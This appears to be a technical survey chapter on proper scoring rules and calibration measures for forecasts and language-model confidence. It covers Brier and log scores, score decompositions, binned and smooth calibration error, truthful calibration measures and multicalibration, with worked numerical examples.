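Rules also differ in whether they penalize overestimates more than underestimates. The Brier score gives the same loss for an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size. The rule that gives a reward of r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one penalizes overestimates more. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with a range of such rewards and found that heavier penalties for overestimates generally produced less overconfident models. In one case, accuracy also fell. On the easier questions in a set of hard mathematics problems, one model's accuracy was 53% when rewarded only for correctness, 51% with the Brier score plus a point for correctness, and 33% with the asymmetric rule.

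### Five rules, one model

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained a separate copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, under each of the five rules in the table above, keeping everything except the reward the same. Each copy estimated the probability of news events, such as André Ventura winning the Portuguese presidential runoff, from articles published before a cutoff date. There were 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions.

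Besides the Brier score, the table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUC. The ECE is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model writes.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Average tokens |
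|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

Predicting the base rate of 28.5% for every test question would score 0.204. Training with any of the five rules improved on the untrained model, although the evidence is weaker for Beta(8,8).

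The ranking of the first four rows is much less secure, because each comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three Brier-trained runs alone ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the first and fourth rows of the table. The log-trained models also had lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, and average AUC was identical. In a further statistical analysis, the Brier-trained models were estimated to have more information about the outcomes and the log-trained models less random noise, a difference that held across the repeated runs.

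Training on a rule did not reliably produce the best score under that rule. In the single-run comparison, the Brier-trained model beat the models trained on the spherical, Beta(8,8) and Beta(2,8) rules, each under the rule it was trained on. So there is little evidence here that a developer can tailor a model to particular users by adjusting the rule's weights, at least with this amount of training.

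The rules also did not get equal amounts of computation, because the model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as many tokens as the one trained with the spherical score. Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for every rule instead of tuning them for each. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose proprietary software built the question set. They conclude that no rule is universally best, which favours no particular product, but another group should repeat the comparison on other data.

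### Why the same optimum gives different models

If training continued until every report equalled the true chance, all five rules would lead to the same probabilities. In practice training stops earlier, so it matters which errors shrink first, and that depends on the rule. In Savage's form, the expected score changes with the report r at the rate (p − r) · G″(r). The incentive to correct a report is therefore the size of the error multiplied by the weight at that report. The Brier score has a weight of 2 everywhere. The log score has a weight of 4 at a report of 0.5 and 51 at 0.02, while Beta(8,8) has a weight of about 3.1 at 0.5 but only 0.0025 at 0.1.

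The Beta(8,8) model was poorly calibrated, probably because its scoring rule provides almost no correction at low probabilities. Fewer than three in ten of the events happened, so many good forecasts are low. Turtel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their training method adds a second source of difference. The model writes eight forecasts for each question, and training makes each forecast more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average of the eight. Suppose there are only two forecasts, 0.02 and 0.30, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are each 0.235 from the average. On another question where the event happens and the forecasts are 0.62 and 0.90, the distance is 0.067, so the first question has 3.5 times as much influence on training. Under the log score the distances are 1.35 and 0.19, so the first question has about 7 times as much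 influence. When training steps are limited, the log score therefore favors eliminating forecasts like 0.02 before refining the others more strongly than the Brier score does.

The standard version of this method also divides each difference by the spread of the scores in the group. Turtel and colleagues omitted this step because it would make the size of the reward depend on which forecasts the model sampled as well as on the scoring rule. Meteorologists had a similar problem with skill scores, which express a forecaster's average score as an improvement over a reference such as the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts.

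## Checking that answers are informative as well as calibrated

A model can be calibrated by assigning the base rate of correct answers to every answer, but this doesn't help users decide which answers to believe. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021) points out that strictly proper scoring rules also take into account how informative the probabilities are.

### Three forecasters and 100 statements

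Suppose 50 of 100 statements look plausible, and 40 of these are true. The other 50 look implausible, and 10 of these are true. Forecaster A gives every statement a probability of 0.5, the base rate. Forecaster B gives the plausible statements 0.8 and the implausible ones 0.2. Forecaster C gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

A's Brier score is 0.25, since every forecast is off by 0.5. On the plausible statements, B scores 0.04 on the 40 true ones and 0.64 on the 10 false ones, for an average of 0.16, and its average on the implausible statements is the same. C scores 0.01 and 0.81 on the same statements, for an average of 0.17.

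A and B are both perfectly calibrated, so they differ only in that B's forecasts are more informative. C's stated probabilities are always off by 0.1. Ranking the three by calibration error would therefore put A ahead of C, although C's forecasts are far more useful. The Brier score puts C well ahead of A and slightly behind B.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three terms in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Take all the statements to which a forecaster gave the probability r, and let o be the fraction of them that are true. By the formula in the introduction, the average Brier score in this group is

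(r − o)² + o(1 − o).

Now average over all the groups, giving each one a weight proportional to its size. The second part is the average of o minus the average of o². The average of o is the base rate, b, and the average of o² is b² plus the variance of o. The second part therefore equals b(1 − b) minus the variance of o, which gives

Brier score = average of (r − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b).

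The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is misleading because a higher value means worse calibration. Resolution measures how much the true rates in the forecaster's groups differ from the base rate. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the base rate.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
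| A: 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C: 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The last row also shows how A and C compare for users who act on a statement only when its stated probability exceeds some threshold. Users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 do better with C. Those with thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 do worse with C, because it leads them to act on statements that are true only 80% of the time. Those with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2 also do worse, because C leads them to ignore statements worth acting on. Everyone else does equally well with either. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and with those weights the gains from using C add up to 0.09 and the losses to 0.01.

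A forecaster can have high resolution and a very poor Brier score. If someone reversed B's forecasts, giving 0.2 to the plausible statements and 0.8 to the implausible ones, resolution would still be 0.09, but reliability would be 0.36 and the Brier score 0.52. A user who realized that the forecasts were reversed could still recover all the information in the originals.

### The same split for other proper rules

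Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper rule for a finite set of outcomes splits in the same way. Uncertainty is the expected score from always stating the base rate. The other two terms replace the squared differences with the rule's own penalty for stating one probability when another is true. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar result for two outcomes in the early 1980s. Gruber and Buettner (2022) extended the split, under some extra conditions, to forecasts that are arbitrary probability distributions in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*.

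The sizes of the miscalibration and resolution terms depend on the scoring rule. With the sign of the log score reversed, so that lower is better, A scores 0.693, B 0.500 and C 0.545. C's miscalibration cancels about 23% of the gain from its resolution, compared with 11% under the Brier score. If C said 0.99 and 0.01 instead, it would score 0.196 under the Brier score, still better than A, but 0.929 under the log score, much worse than A. A developer who has only the log scores might conclude that this version of C knows less than A, when it knows as much as B.

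Bröcker explains when the choice of proper rule can't change how two forecasters rank. Following DeGroot and Fienberg, he calls one forecaster sufficient for another if the second's forecasts can be imitated using only the first's and, if necessary, random draws. B is sufficient for A, because anyone can imitate A by ignoring B's forecasts and always saying 0.5. If both forecasters are calibrated and one is sufficient for the other, the sufficient one scores at least as well under every proper rule. If either is miscalibrated, or if each has information the other lacks, the ranking can depend on the rule.

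### Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest forecaster among those that are calibrated. They illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 occasions, in which a quantity such as temperature varies around a different average each time. An ideal forecaster knows each occasion's average, while a "climatological" forecaster always states the long-run distribution. Both pass the usual calibration check. Their 90% ranges contain the outcome 90.0% of the time for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one. But the climatological forecaster is less sharp, with ranges that average 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. Two proper scores, which combine calibration and sharpness in one number, also rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last of the four forecasters in the simulation.

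For yes/no questions, the principle and the Brier score give the same ranking of calibrated forecasters. If every stated probability r equals the true rate o, reliability is zero and resolution is the average of (r − b)², which is also a natural measure of sharpness. The Brier score is then uncertainty minus sharpness, so the sharpest calibrated forecaster has the best score.

The two criteria can disagree when some forecasters are miscalibrated. Applied strictly, "subject to calibration" excludes C and leaves A, whereas a proper score ranks C higher because its forecasts are much more informative and only slightly miscalibrated. The proper score is the better guide here because C's fault is easy to repair. An auditor who notices that C's 0.9 means 0.8 and its 0.1 means 0.2 can relabel the forecasts and obtain B. No relabelling turns A into B, since A's forecasts don't distinguish plausible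 statements from implausible ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. Bröcker's version is that, of all the forecasts one could compute from a forecaster's statements, the recalibrated ones have the best expected score.

Sharpness and resolution are easy to confuse because they are equal when forecasts are calibrated, but only resolution depends on the outcomes. A forecaster who tosses a coin for each statement and says 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly is as sharp as C, since both stay 0.4 away from the base rate. But about half the statements given each probability are true, so the coin-tosser's resolution is about 0, reliability is about 0.16 and the Brier score is about 0.41. An auditor who measured only sharpness could not tell which forecaster to use.

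Inconsistent terminology makes this confusion worse. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a 1963 split of the Brier score into "validity" and "sharpness", where sharpness meant the loss from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. Other writers have called this quantity resolution or refinement loss. Refinement loss, now the usual term in machine learning, equals uncertainty minus resolution, so it is 0.25 for A and 0.16 for both B and C. Bröcker notes that resolution is "also called" sharpness. Because the names vary, it is safer to compare papers by their formulas.

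### Grouping loss

B is calibrated and informative, but its probabilities might still leave out useful information. Suppose that 25 of the 50 plausible statements are about geography and are all true, while the other 25 are about medicine and only 15 are true. B's 0.8 is correct for the 50 together, but too low for the geography statements and too high for the medical ones. A forecaster who said 1.0 for geography and 0.6 for medicine would have an average Brier score of 0.12 instead of 0.16.

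Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the difference of 0.04 grouping loss. It is the loss from giving the same probability to cases with different true chances. Their version of the decomposition is

expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss is the reliability term. Irreducible loss is what remains for an ideal forecaster who makes full use of the available information.

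In Kull and Flach's worked example, a model assigns 0.9 to four cases and 0.3 to four others. Three of the first four turn out positive, as do two of the second four. The Brier score as defined here is 0.25, of which 0.031 is calibration loss, 0.031 is grouping loss and 0.188 is irreducible. (Kull and Flach add the errors for both classes, so their figures are twice as large.) Always stating the base rate of 5/8, without looking at the cases, would give a better score of 0.234. Recalibration would lower the model's score to 0.219. To lower it further, the model would have to distinguish between two of the cases it gave 0.9, which were certain to be positive, and the other two, which had an even chance.

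A plot of stated probabilities against observed rates does not show grouping loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an extreme example in which half of the cases have a 0.9 chance of being positive and the other half have a 0.1 chance. If a forecaster always says 0.5, their point on the plot falls exactly on the diagonal, but their grouping loss is 0.16.

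Their formulas for the Brier score also imply that resolution plus grouping loss equals the variance of the true chances. The questions and the information available about them fix this variance, so a forecaster can gain resolution only by reducing grouping loss. This means no calibrated forecaster of yes/no events can be sharper than the ideal one, if we measure sharpness by variance. For forecasts of continuous quantities, Gneiting and colleagues could only conjecture that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast. They found that some weaker kinds of calibration allow forecasts sharper than the ideal ones, so whether the principle holds depends on how strict the calibration requirement is.

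Which part of the loss is irreducible depends on what information the forecaster could have used. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make this explicit by letting the "available information" vary. In question answering, the text of a trivia question determines the answer, so an ideal forecaster would always give a probability of 0 or 1. The irreducible loss is then zero, and a calibrated model's entire loss is grouping loss. This gives a developer little guidance. It is probably more useful to ask how much of the loss could be avoided by predicting the model's errors from its internal state, since better training of the stated probabilities could remove that part.

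Measuring grouping loss requires an estimate of the true chances. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using the probabilities from a strong reference model, so the result is only as good as that model. Mimori and colleagues instead use medical images that several experts have labelled independently. The share of experts who choose a diagnosis estimates the chance that an expert would choose it. The squared difference between this share and the model's probability then estimates the sum of the model's calibration loss and grouping loss. This simple estimate is biased, since with two labels per image and evenly divided experts, a perfect model would appear to have a loss of 0.125. They therefore subtract a correction, which requires at least two labels for each image. An auditor without such data can still compare accuracy across topics among answers with the same stated probability,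 which is a first step towards requiring calibration within groups.

### What to report beside the total score

A developer can't tell from a Brier score alone whether to recalibrate a model or make its forecasts more informative. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a method for separating the two that also works for other scores. The developer scores the forecasts as issued, the same forecasts after recalibration, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, and resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score. For C, the three scores are 0.17, 0.16 and 0.25.

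Recalibration can make a model look better than it is if the correction is fitted on the same answers used to score it. If a model gives 100 different probabilities to 100 questions, each group contains one question, and its observed rate is either 0 or 1. Replacing each probability with that rate gives a perfect score of 0 and the largest possible resolution, even if the model was guessing. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that computing the split on a sample overstates what recalibration can achieve. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado advise fitting the correction on separate data.

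Two common shortcuts are poor substitutes for the full split. Some papers measure calibration with the Brier score, but Gruber and Buettner point out that the score also reflects how well the model fits the data. C has a better Brier score than A but worse calibration. Other papers call a model calibrated when its average stated probability matches the base rate. Kull and Flach call such a model "adjusted", which is a much weaker property than calibration. C passes this test because its average is exactly 0.5, even though it is off by 0.1 on every statement.

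Publishing how many answers received each stated probability also helps, because readers can then easily recognize a model that assigns 62% to every answer.

### Why scores on different question sets don't compare

Suppose only 5% of the statements in a set are true. A forecaster who always says 0.05 gets a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than B's 0.16, without knowing anything about individual statements. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, say this happens because the Brier score depends on how common the positive outcome is.

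Turtel and colleagues' Brier-trained model scored 0.165 on news events, close to B's 0.16. But it improved on the base-rate score for its questions by only about 19%, while B improved on A's score by 36%.

Correcting a Brier score for the base rate does not correct it for the difficulty of the questions. For example, one set of questions might ask whether fair coin tosses will land heads, and another might ask whether sums are correct, with half of the sums correct. The uncertainty term is 0.25 for both sets, but the best possible Brier score is 0.25 for the coin tosses and 0 for the sums. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the models answered the same questions.

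Even on the same questions, the model with the better Brier score may be less useful when each model states its confidence in its own answers. The introduction's model, which got 85% of 1,000 questions right and always stated 85%, had a Brier score of about 0.13 and zero resolution. Suppose another model gets 62% right, stating 90% for 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 34% for the other 500, of which 170 are right. It is also calibrated, with a higher resolution of 0.078 but a worse Brier score of 0.157. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses five, users should act only on probabilities above 5/6. They would then accept all 1,000 answers from the more accurate model and gain 850 − 5 × 150 = 100 points. From the other model they would accept only the 500 answers at 90% and gain 450 − 5 × 50 = 200 points.

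## Measuring calibration from a limited sample

In the earlier examples, the true rates were known. For instance, 40 of forecaster B's 50 plausible statements were true. An auditor of a real model has only a sample of answers and must use it to estimate how often answers stated with 80% confidence are right. Both chance and the usual ways of summarizing the sample distort that estimate.

### From a list of answers to one number

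The auditor first asks the model questions that it did not see in training and records each stated confidence, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. The next step is a reliability diagram, which plots the share of right answers against the stated confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Many models hardly ever state exactly the same number twice, so the auditor usually sorts the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plots one point per bin. The binned form of the expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

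ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers and states only three different confidences.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.055.

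The auditor then puts an interval on the measured error, usually with a bootstrap. This means drawing 200 answers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recomputing the error. The auditor does this perhaps a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the recomputed errors.

### What chance adds

An absolute gap can't be negative, so chance fluctuations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a model states 0.5 for ten answers and its true accuracy on such answers is 0.5. It gets exactly five right only about a quarter of the time, and the share it gets right differs from 0.5 by 0.12 on average.

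| Answers in the bin | Average gap by chance, true rate 0.5 | True rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

A perfectly calibrated model that stated the same confidences as the one with 200 answers would have an average ECE of about 0.04 and would exceed 0.055 more than one time in ten, so the audit has not established any miscalibration. The bootstrap doesn't help here, because each resample adds new chance fluctuations to those already in the sample. It is better to simulate the calibrated model, marking each 0.9 answer right with probability 0.9 and so on, and to check how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) applies the same idea to the reliability diagram, with bands that show where a calibrated forecaster's curve would usually lie.

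In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five scoring rules, four of the trained models had ECEs between 0.043 and 0.057 on 965 questions. If those questions were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.03 because of sampling noise.

Gruber and Buettner show that the upward bias grows as the test set shrinks, and that it changes fastest for well-calibrated models. If the true gap is 0.2 in a bin of 100 answers, upward and downward fluctuations nearly cancel, and the measured gap averages 0.2. If the true gap is 0, fluctuations in either direction count as error, and the measured gap averages about 0.04. A recalibration that reduced the true gap from 0.2 to 0 would therefore appear to reduce it only to about 0.04.

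Debiased estimators subtract the expected contribution of chance. For n answers with the same stated confidence and a true rate p of being right, the squared gap is too large by p(1 − p)/n on average. If s is the observed share right, s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that excess. In the example of 200 answers, the correction reduces the root-mean-square gap from 0.055 to 0.012. The corrected squared gap is negative in two of the three groups, and such negative values must be allowed for the average to be right.

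### What bins hide and what they create

Binning can also make the calibration error look too small. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8. Half its answers have a stated confidence of 0.62 and are right 78% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 0.78 and are right 62% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its gap is 0, although every stated confidence is off by 0.16.

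The exact ECE removes the bins and compares each exact confidence with its own true rate, but a tiny change in the forecasts can change it greatly. A forecaster who says 0.5 for every statement, when half are true, has an exact ECE of 0, the best possible value. If the forecaster instead says 0.49 before every failure and 0.51 before every success, each forecast changes by only 0.01, but the exact ECE rises to 0.49 because everything stated at 0.49 fails and everything stated at 0.51 succeeds.

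Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use a version of this example and point out that the binned figure depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts and the figure is 0.49. With fifteen, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the figure is 0. They also cite two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

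The exact ECE is also impossible to estimate in general, because estimating it requires several answers at each exact confidence. This is not a problem for a model that states only multiples of 10%, but it is serious for confidences computed from a model's internal probabilities, which can take almost any value.

One way to avoid bins is to sort the answers by confidence and plot a running total of outcome minus confidence. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend such cumulative plots because any choice of bin width trades statistical certainty against detail. The slope of the plot shows the miscalibration. But the jump remains. For the 0.49/0.51 forecaster, the running total divided by the number of answers falls to −0.245 before it returns to zero.

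### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues therefore define the quantity that a calibration measure should approximate. This quantity, the distance from calibration, is the smallest average change to a forecaster's probabilities that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the 0.49/0.51 forecaster it is at most 0.01, because moving every forecast to 0.5 would make them calibrated. The exact ECE is the average change from replacing each forecast with its group's true rate. This also makes the forecasts calibrated, but a smaller change is sometimes enough, so the ECE is an upper bound on the distance.

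A list of confidences and outcomes doesn't determine the distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster. That forecaster might give different confidences to two questions that the model gave the same confidence, and the list doesn't record whether the questions differ in a way that would allow this. Błasiok and colleagues bound the distance by the smallest and largest values consistent with the list, and prove that the largest is at most four times the square root of the smallest. If the smallest is 0.01, for example, the largest is at most 0.4. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest value is hard to estimate from a sample unless the sample size grows with the number of different confidences the model uses.

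The smallest value can be estimated. The smooth calibration error is

the maximum over w of the average of w(p) × (y − p),

where p is the stated confidence, y is the outcome and w is a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on p. The weight may not change by more than p does. Without that last condition, w could be −1 at 0.49 and +1 at 0.51, and the result would be the exact ECE of 0.49. With it, the two weights can differ by only 0.02, and the result is 0.245 × 0.02, or about 0.005. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this error is always between half and twice the smallest distance. They compute it by linear programming, a standard optimization method. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the desired precision, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many answers.

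They also recommend a kernel measure. It multiplies the errors y − p of two answers, gives the product more weight when the two confidences are close, and takes the square root of the average over all pairs. If a model is calibrated, errors at nearby confidences don't tend to share a sign, so the products average to about zero. The weight has to be the Laplace kernel, e to the power of minus the distance between the confidences, because with the more familiar Gaussian kernel the measure can be very close to zero for a clearly miscalibrated forecaster.

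*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) introduces SmoothECE, a measure that stays closer to the familiar diagram. It replaces the bins with a moving weighted average of the errors y − p, then adds up the absolute values of the result along the confidence scale. A wider average gives a lower error, so the method uses the width that equals the error it produces, found by repeatedly halving the search range. In the paper's opening illustration, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and SmoothECE is 0.138, with a bootstrap margin of 0.016. The free package relplot draws the diagram and computes the interval.

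Here is what each measure gives for the 0.49/0.51 forecaster on a large sample:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 10 bins | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 15 bins | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | about 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.005 |
| Laplace kernel error | 0.05 |
| SmoothECE | 0.06 |

Whether these low values are the right ones depends on what the measure is used for. If the forecasts are reversed, so that 0.51 comes before every failure and 0.49 before every success, the smooth calibration error is still about 0.005, but a user who acts on any forecast above 0.5 is wrong every time. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a forecaster's smooth calibration error can be arbitrarily small while some user loses as much as possible, even though that user would lose nothing if the forecasts were relabelled. Smooth measures are useful for estimating how far a model's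 forecasts are from calibrated ones, but they are weaker evidence for a user with a sharp threshold near many of the forecasts.

An auditor who has to use bins can still bound the distance from calibration, because Błasiok and colleagues prove that it is at most the binned ECE plus the bin width. With ten equal-width bins and leaving sampling error aside, an ECE of 0.04 guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.14.

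### Why calibration error should not be the reward

If a developer trains a model on a calibration measure, even a good one, the model can do well by stating the base rate for every answer. There are less obvious ways too. Suppose the model has given 100 answers at 80% and only 75 were right. If it also labels 25 answers it is sure of as 80%, and all 25 are right, then 100 of the 125 are right and the group is perfectly calibrated. But users can no longer tell that the model was sure of those 25. The Brier score would add a penalty of 0.04 for each of them.

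*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner example, in which outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 1,000 blocks the coin tosses probably won't split exactly evenly, so the honest forecaster will probably have a small calibration error. A dishonest forecaster also says 0.5 for the toss, but then says 0.5 again for the certain 0 if the toss gave 1, or for the certain 1 if the toss gave 0, and forecasts the remaining outcome honestly. In each block, the two forecasts of 0.5 are then followed by one 0 and one 1, so the calibration error is exactly zero. The dishonest forecaster's average Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

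A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the events. As Haghtalab and colleagues recount, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who picks probabilities partly at random can keep the expected total calibration error over T yes/no events to the order of T^(2/3), so the average error per event shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing all the earlier forecasts. The randomness is essential because an adversary who could predict the next forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast probability of rain was below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast was off by at least 0.5.

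In a later and simpler version of the proof, the forecaster uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast for each. At 0 this total can't be negative, and at 1 it can't be positive. So either some grid point has a total of exactly zero, and the forecaster uses it, or some point has a positive total and the next one up has a negative total. In the second case, the forecaster picks between the two at random, with odds that make the expected changes nearly cancel whatever the outcome is. The method needs only past outcomes, so a long record of good calibration is no evidence that a forecaster can tell one question from another.

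### Calibration measures that favour honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does about as well as possible by stating them. Of the existing measures they examined, only proper scoring rules are truthful, and those don't measure calibration alone. The smooth calibration error fails whenever the events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The honest forecaster's total error over T events is then at least of order √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T.

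They toss a coin for each forecast to decide whether it counts, compute the smooth calibration error on the forecasts that do, and average over all possible tosses. The dishonest forecaster in the blocks of three then no longer knows which random outcomes need balancing. They prove that an honest forecaster's penalty is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, however long the sequence, which still leaves some room to gain by misreporting. They also prove that a forecaster with no knowledge of the events can keep the total penalty to the order of √T, so the measure doesn't reward information either.

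The coin tosses are not enough for every measure. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) studies U-calibration, which measures the loss to users who act on the forecasts, whatever their payoffs. A forecaster can lower this measure by giving biased probabilities early and cancelling the bias later. Counting only a random subset limits the gain from this trick to a constant factor, but two other tricks still work, one of which exploits jumps like the one between 0.49 and 0.51.

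Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) made honesty exactly optimal for the simpler case of a batch of answers scored together. Their measure splits the answers at a random confidence threshold, adds up y − p on each side, divides each total by the number of answers n, squares the two results and adds them. It then averages over thresholds. If the questions are independent draws, the expected value works out as

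(Brier score)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (squared systematic error on the two sides, averaged over thresholds).

Honesty minimizes both terms, but the part that rewards informative answers is the Brier score divided by n. The calibrated forecasters A and B from the last section have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.16, so with 1,000 questions they differ by only 0.00009 on this part. As a training reward, the Brier score itself also rewards honesty and gives a much stronger incentive to be informative.

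### What an auditor should ask for

The number of answers at each confidence level matters more than the total. Estimating the share of answers that are correct to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 answers at the 80% level and about 380 at the 50% level. A reliability diagram with answers spread evenly across ten levels therefore needs a few thousand questions, and an audit of 200 questions can detect only gross overconfidence.

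A proper score should accompany any calibration error, because the base-rate forecaster and Foster and Vohra's forecaster both do well on calibration error alone. It is also better for judging a recalibration, because a correction that never maps two different confidences to the same value changes only the calibration part of the Brier score. Gruber and Buettner found that an estimate based on this fact stayed reliable at every test-set size they tried, while the common calibration estimators could greatly overstate or understate the improvement. Reliability diagrams also need to show more than calibration. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found SmoothECE plots hard to use for comparing two recalibration methods because they don't display sharpness. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, places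 separate histograms of the confidences of right and wrong answers under its curve.

The report should also give the exact estimator and its settings, including the number and type of bins or the smoothing width, because different measures can share a name. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two measures called "Smooth ECE", one with a fixed width of 0.01 and the other with the self-adjusting width, and warns against confusing either with the smooth calibration error.

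## Requiring calibration within groups of questions: multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Suppose a model states 70% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, half about history and half about medicine, and gets 700 right. If 450 of the correct answers are about history and 250 about medicine, the model is right 90% of the time in history and 50% in medicine. Its point on a reliability diagram is still on the diagonal, but a doctor who relies on the medical answers will be misled half the time. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a perfectly calibrated model is overconfident about citations in functional analysis and underconfident about US state capitals.

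This is the grouping loss described earlier. The Brier score of these answers is 0.21. Stating 90% for history and 50% for medicine would lower it to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

### Calibration in every group at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group in a large collection. For example, when the model states a probability of 70% for its answers to medical questions, about 70% of those answers must be correct. The same must hold for every other group and stated probability. The groups may overlap, so a question about the history of surgery counts towards both history and medicine.

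Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were originally concerned with fairness. A lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The prediction would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would turn away members who were very likely to repay. Requiring calibration among those members too would prevent this. Only perfect predictions would be calibrated for every conceivable set of people, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only for groups that a rule in a chosen class, such as all combinations of four attributes, can identify from the available data.

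Any workable definition must allow small calibration gaps, and the size of the allowance matters most for small groups. Detommaso and colleagues multiply the average squared gap in each group by the group's share of all answers, and require the result to be below a tolerance α. With α = 0.001, a group containing half the answers can have a typical gap of at most about 4 percentage points, but a group containing 1% of them can have a gap of 32 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead apply the same tolerance to every group above a minimum size. An auditor checking answers about a rare disease therefore needs to know which definition the developer used.

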